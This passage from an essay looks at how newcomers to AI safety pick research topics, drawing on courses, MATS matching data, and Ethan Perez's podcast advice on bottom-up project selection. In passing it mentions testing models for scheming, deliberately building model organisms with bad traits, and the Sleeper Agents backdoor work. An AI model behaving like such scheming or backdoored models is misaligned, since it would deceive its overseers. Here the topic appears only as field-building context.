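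### From the field to a topic

Most newcomers learn about particular research agendas in a course. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that MATS chose all five of its pilot participants from the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, now run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. The course's reading list therefore influenced which agendas the first MATS participants knew about.

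The clearest first-person account of changing topics also credits a course. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer writes that the unit on mechanistic interpretability "changed what I'm working on". This is one person's account, written a few weeks after finishing the course, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

Courses also determine what people are able to work on. ARENA, a London programme that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety, had 571 applicants for its summer 2026 session, and 26 people finished it. They spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations (tests of what models can or will do), then did a project. Their average self-rated skill rose from 3.7 to 6.4 out of 10 in interpretability and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. The programme had no week on the theory of agents, so anyone who wanted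 to work on that afterwards would have had to start almost from scratch.

Money also limits newcomers' choice of topic. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports that, of 61 people who answered a survey after the AI Safety Fundamentals course, most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and only two planned to seek funding. People with grants can pursue their own questions, but those in jobs or fellowships mostly work on an employer's or mentor's. In 2025, 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how people could prepare for a job. They most often suggested courses and fellowships, with BlueDot's courses first and MATS third, according to *Survey results*.

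The need for computing power draws people towards industry. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, a former guest on The Inside View, says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. Adam Gleave adds that university computer science isn't organised to pay for such models. A job can also take someone out of alignment research. MATS found three alumni from before 2024 who described their work as AI capabilities, two of whom were working on pretraining at Anthropic.

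The best figures on how people end up with a topic come from MATS, which had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. Those who reached the last stage ranked the mentor groups they wanted to join, and the mentors ranked them. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* gives the results for the 108 people who accepted a place:

| Where the fellow had ranked their mentor group | Fellows |
|---|---|
| First | 40 |
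| Second | 21 |
| Third | 5 |
| Fourth or lower | 24 |
| Not on their list | 18 |

Many of the 18 hadn't submitted a list. Among the other 90, 73% got one of their top three choices and 27% got their fourth choice or lower, so mentors decided what a sizeable minority worked on. The table may overstate the mentors' influence, because someone who ranked four interpretability groups could get the fourth and still work on interpretability. It also leaves out the 95% of applicants who didn't become fellows.

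Earlier experience also affects which topic a newcomer works on. For the experimental track, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, and MATS reduced that half by 40% if the applicant's experience was far from their chosen mentors' work, so someone with otherwise full marks would score 80 instead of 100. A first project therefore makes it easier to get a place on the same topic later, and whatever led to that project could have a lasting effect.

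Mentors also want different strengths. MATS (2026) found that interpretability mentors put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills, while mentors who test what models can do weighed technical and research skills more evenly. Some of the sorting is close to luck. In three earlier cohorts, applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings.

MATS chooses its mentors. After its winter 2023–24 programme, it said it would move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and support mentors in AI governance. A commenter on the MATS retrospective argued that the cohort's interests were "a function of the program and its selection process" rather than a fixed fact about newcomers. If the commenter is right, the number of people who enter a research agenda depends partly on how many researchers working on it agree to mentor.

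### Ethan Perez on choosing a project

Interviews can also teach newcomers how to choose what to work on. In an episode that Trazzi (2024) released in April, Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, explains how to select research projects. The interviewers were Mikita Balesni, who tests models for scheming at Apollo Research, and Henry Sleight, who was then working on a project under Perez.

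Perez describes two approaches. A top-down researcher chooses a problem and then looks for a way to make progress on it. A bottom-up researcher notices that a technique seems to work, keeps going, and figures out along the way what problem it might help with. Perez thinks the bottom-up approach is underrated in alignment. Many junior researchers spend a month or more reading, find a good criticism of every idea, and lose motivation, when they could have run a small experiment in an hour.

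Perez's own example is situational awareness, the subject of one of the Evans papers that Trazzi covered. He woke up with an idea for a question to ask a model, tried it, and got an interesting result. He hadn't compared the topic with others, but he knew that people cared about it and could see how to make progress.

After about a day of experiments, he writes up the results and why they might matter, then asks people inside and outside Anthropic to comment. At this stage, the most relevant criticism is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it succeeded. He is wary of projects where each experiment takes more than a day, because he can't run one overnight and see the result in the morning. He is also wary if the first result would take a month, though he accepts that some ideas are worth it.

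Perez advises people to compare a project with the best alternative, since almost any project looks useful on its own. He had been paying contractors to write test questions for models, and each batch took about a week. Over one weekend he got a language model to write them and ended up with hundreds of sets. He then dropped his main project because the new one was clearly more promising.

But he wouldn't recommend that most junior researchers work on two projects at once. Every project takes a fixed amount of time for meetings, reading and learning the code, which he puts at roughly 20 hours a week for a beginner. Someone who works 20 hours a week achieves almost nothing, and someone who works 30 gets about ten useful hours. At 60 hours or more, he thinks progress grows faster than the hours worked. By this estimate, a newcomer with a full-time job and 15 free hours a week can't get much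 done on a project like his, however well they choose it.

Sleight asked whether the method worked for Perez only because he had good intuitions about alignment. Perez said his weren't particularly strong, but that it helped to be at Anthropic, where colleagues are naturally drawn to certain problems. He later said that the pure bottom-up approach would probably be less effective for junior researchers without a mentor to suggest a direction or give feedback on theirs. So the advice is much better suited to someone in a full-time fellowship who runs quick experiments on language models than to someone working alone, who may have nobody to send a two-page proposal to.

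Perez's advice also depends on the subject. He would tell someone working on attacks against image models to read more first, because researchers have already tried most of the easy ideas. He also thinks experiments give little guidance on conceptual questions, such as which model organism to build (a model that researchers deliberately give a bad trait to study it). Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about that question, which is partly how Perez's group arrived at *Sleeper Agents*, one of its best-known results.

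A commenter under the transcript called the method a recipe for "very mediocre projects". The commenter argued that work chosen because it is quick and other people are talking about it adds almost nothing, since someone else would probably have done it anyway. Perez replied with caveats he wished he had included in the interview, and guessed that they disagreed about whether alignment lacks ideas or people to carry them out. A newcomer can do useful work on a popular topic if the field lacks people, but the criticism is hard to answer if it lacks ideas. It then applies more strongly to a beginner than to Perez, who can often tell when a quick result is unusual.

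Perez's caveats aren't in the recording, so people who only listened missed them. BlueDot's *About this blog* instead recommends choosing a problem first and not letting current vacancies decide, which is closer to the top-down approach. A listener who followed Perez closely would tend to pick subjects that researchers already discuss and can test easily. The episode could therefore change what someone works on while mostly adding people to agendas that were already growing.

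### Whether interviews lead newcomers or follow the field

Interviews may steer newcomers through the choice of guests. Filan has recorded 11 interviews on interpretability and apparently none mainly on AI welfare, so listeners get a detailed introduction to one and not the other. The hosts also know the people who offer places to newcomers. Filan worked at MATS when he told listeners which past guests they could apply to work with. Trazzi's interview with Neel Nanda has a three-and-a-half-minute chapter on getting started in interpretability, and Hubinger's interview ends with him describing the people he would be excited to hire.

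Applicants' preferences also seem flexible enough for a podcast interview to change them. In the 2026 MATS round, many people applied to mentors they hadn't selected at the first stage. Some had left that question blank, as 52 of 538 did on the tracks where it was optional. Others had presumably learned more about the mentors in the meantime, and listening to a long interview would be a good way to do that.

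The argument that interviews mostly follow the field is based on timing. Singular learning theory was attracting researchers and money before Filan interviewed Daniel Murfet. The timing is even clearer for interpretability, which MATS considered too dominant in its winter 2023–24 programme, though AXRP had released only three interviews on it by November 2023. Trazzi interviewed Nanda, but one chapter covers how Nanda had mentored nine people at once through MATS, so the places for newcomers existed before the interview.

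Governance fits this account too. Filan recorded his first interview on it in November 2023, and MATS announced its plan to support governance mentors after the programme that began that winter. Filan and MATS were more likely responding to the same changes in the field than to each other.

These observations are better at ruling out a large effect than a small one, and a small effect could still matter. Suppose 300 people hear an episode and 1% of them take up the guest's agenda. Those three people would hardly affect the results of a survey of the whole field, but they would be a lot for a small agenda. MATS had about 100 mentors and 108 fellows in its 2026 cohort, roughly one fellow per mentor, and Timaeus launched with four people.

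Nobody seems to have written that a particular episode of AXRP or The Inside View led them to take up an agenda. The closest accounts are secondhand reports from Habryka and kave about the interviews on infra-Bayesianism and singular learning theory, but both are about understanding an agenda. Understanding infra-Bayesianism better can also lead someone to decide not to work on it.

Training programmes haven't measured their counterfactual effect either, although they have far more money and data than podcasts. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* looked at 17 of them and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Programmes could compare participants with the applicants they narrowly rejected, whose scores and contact details they already have. Podcasts have no equivalent record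 of people who nearly listened.

When Kidd appeared in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, the episode notes gave listeners a dedicated link to be notified when MATS applications opened. MATS could roughly measure the episode's effect on recruitment by counting the people who used the link and later applied, though the count would include some who already meant to apply.

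MATS has application data for five cohorts, so it could test whether interviews affect topic choice by checking whether more applicants ranked a mentor highly after that mentor appeared on AXRP, compared with mentors who hadn't appeared. But Filan named only five past guests among the mentors in 2024, so this comparison would detect only a large effect. Mentors may also get invited onto a podcast just as their work is becoming popular. Adding a question to the application form about what led people to their first choice would be easier.
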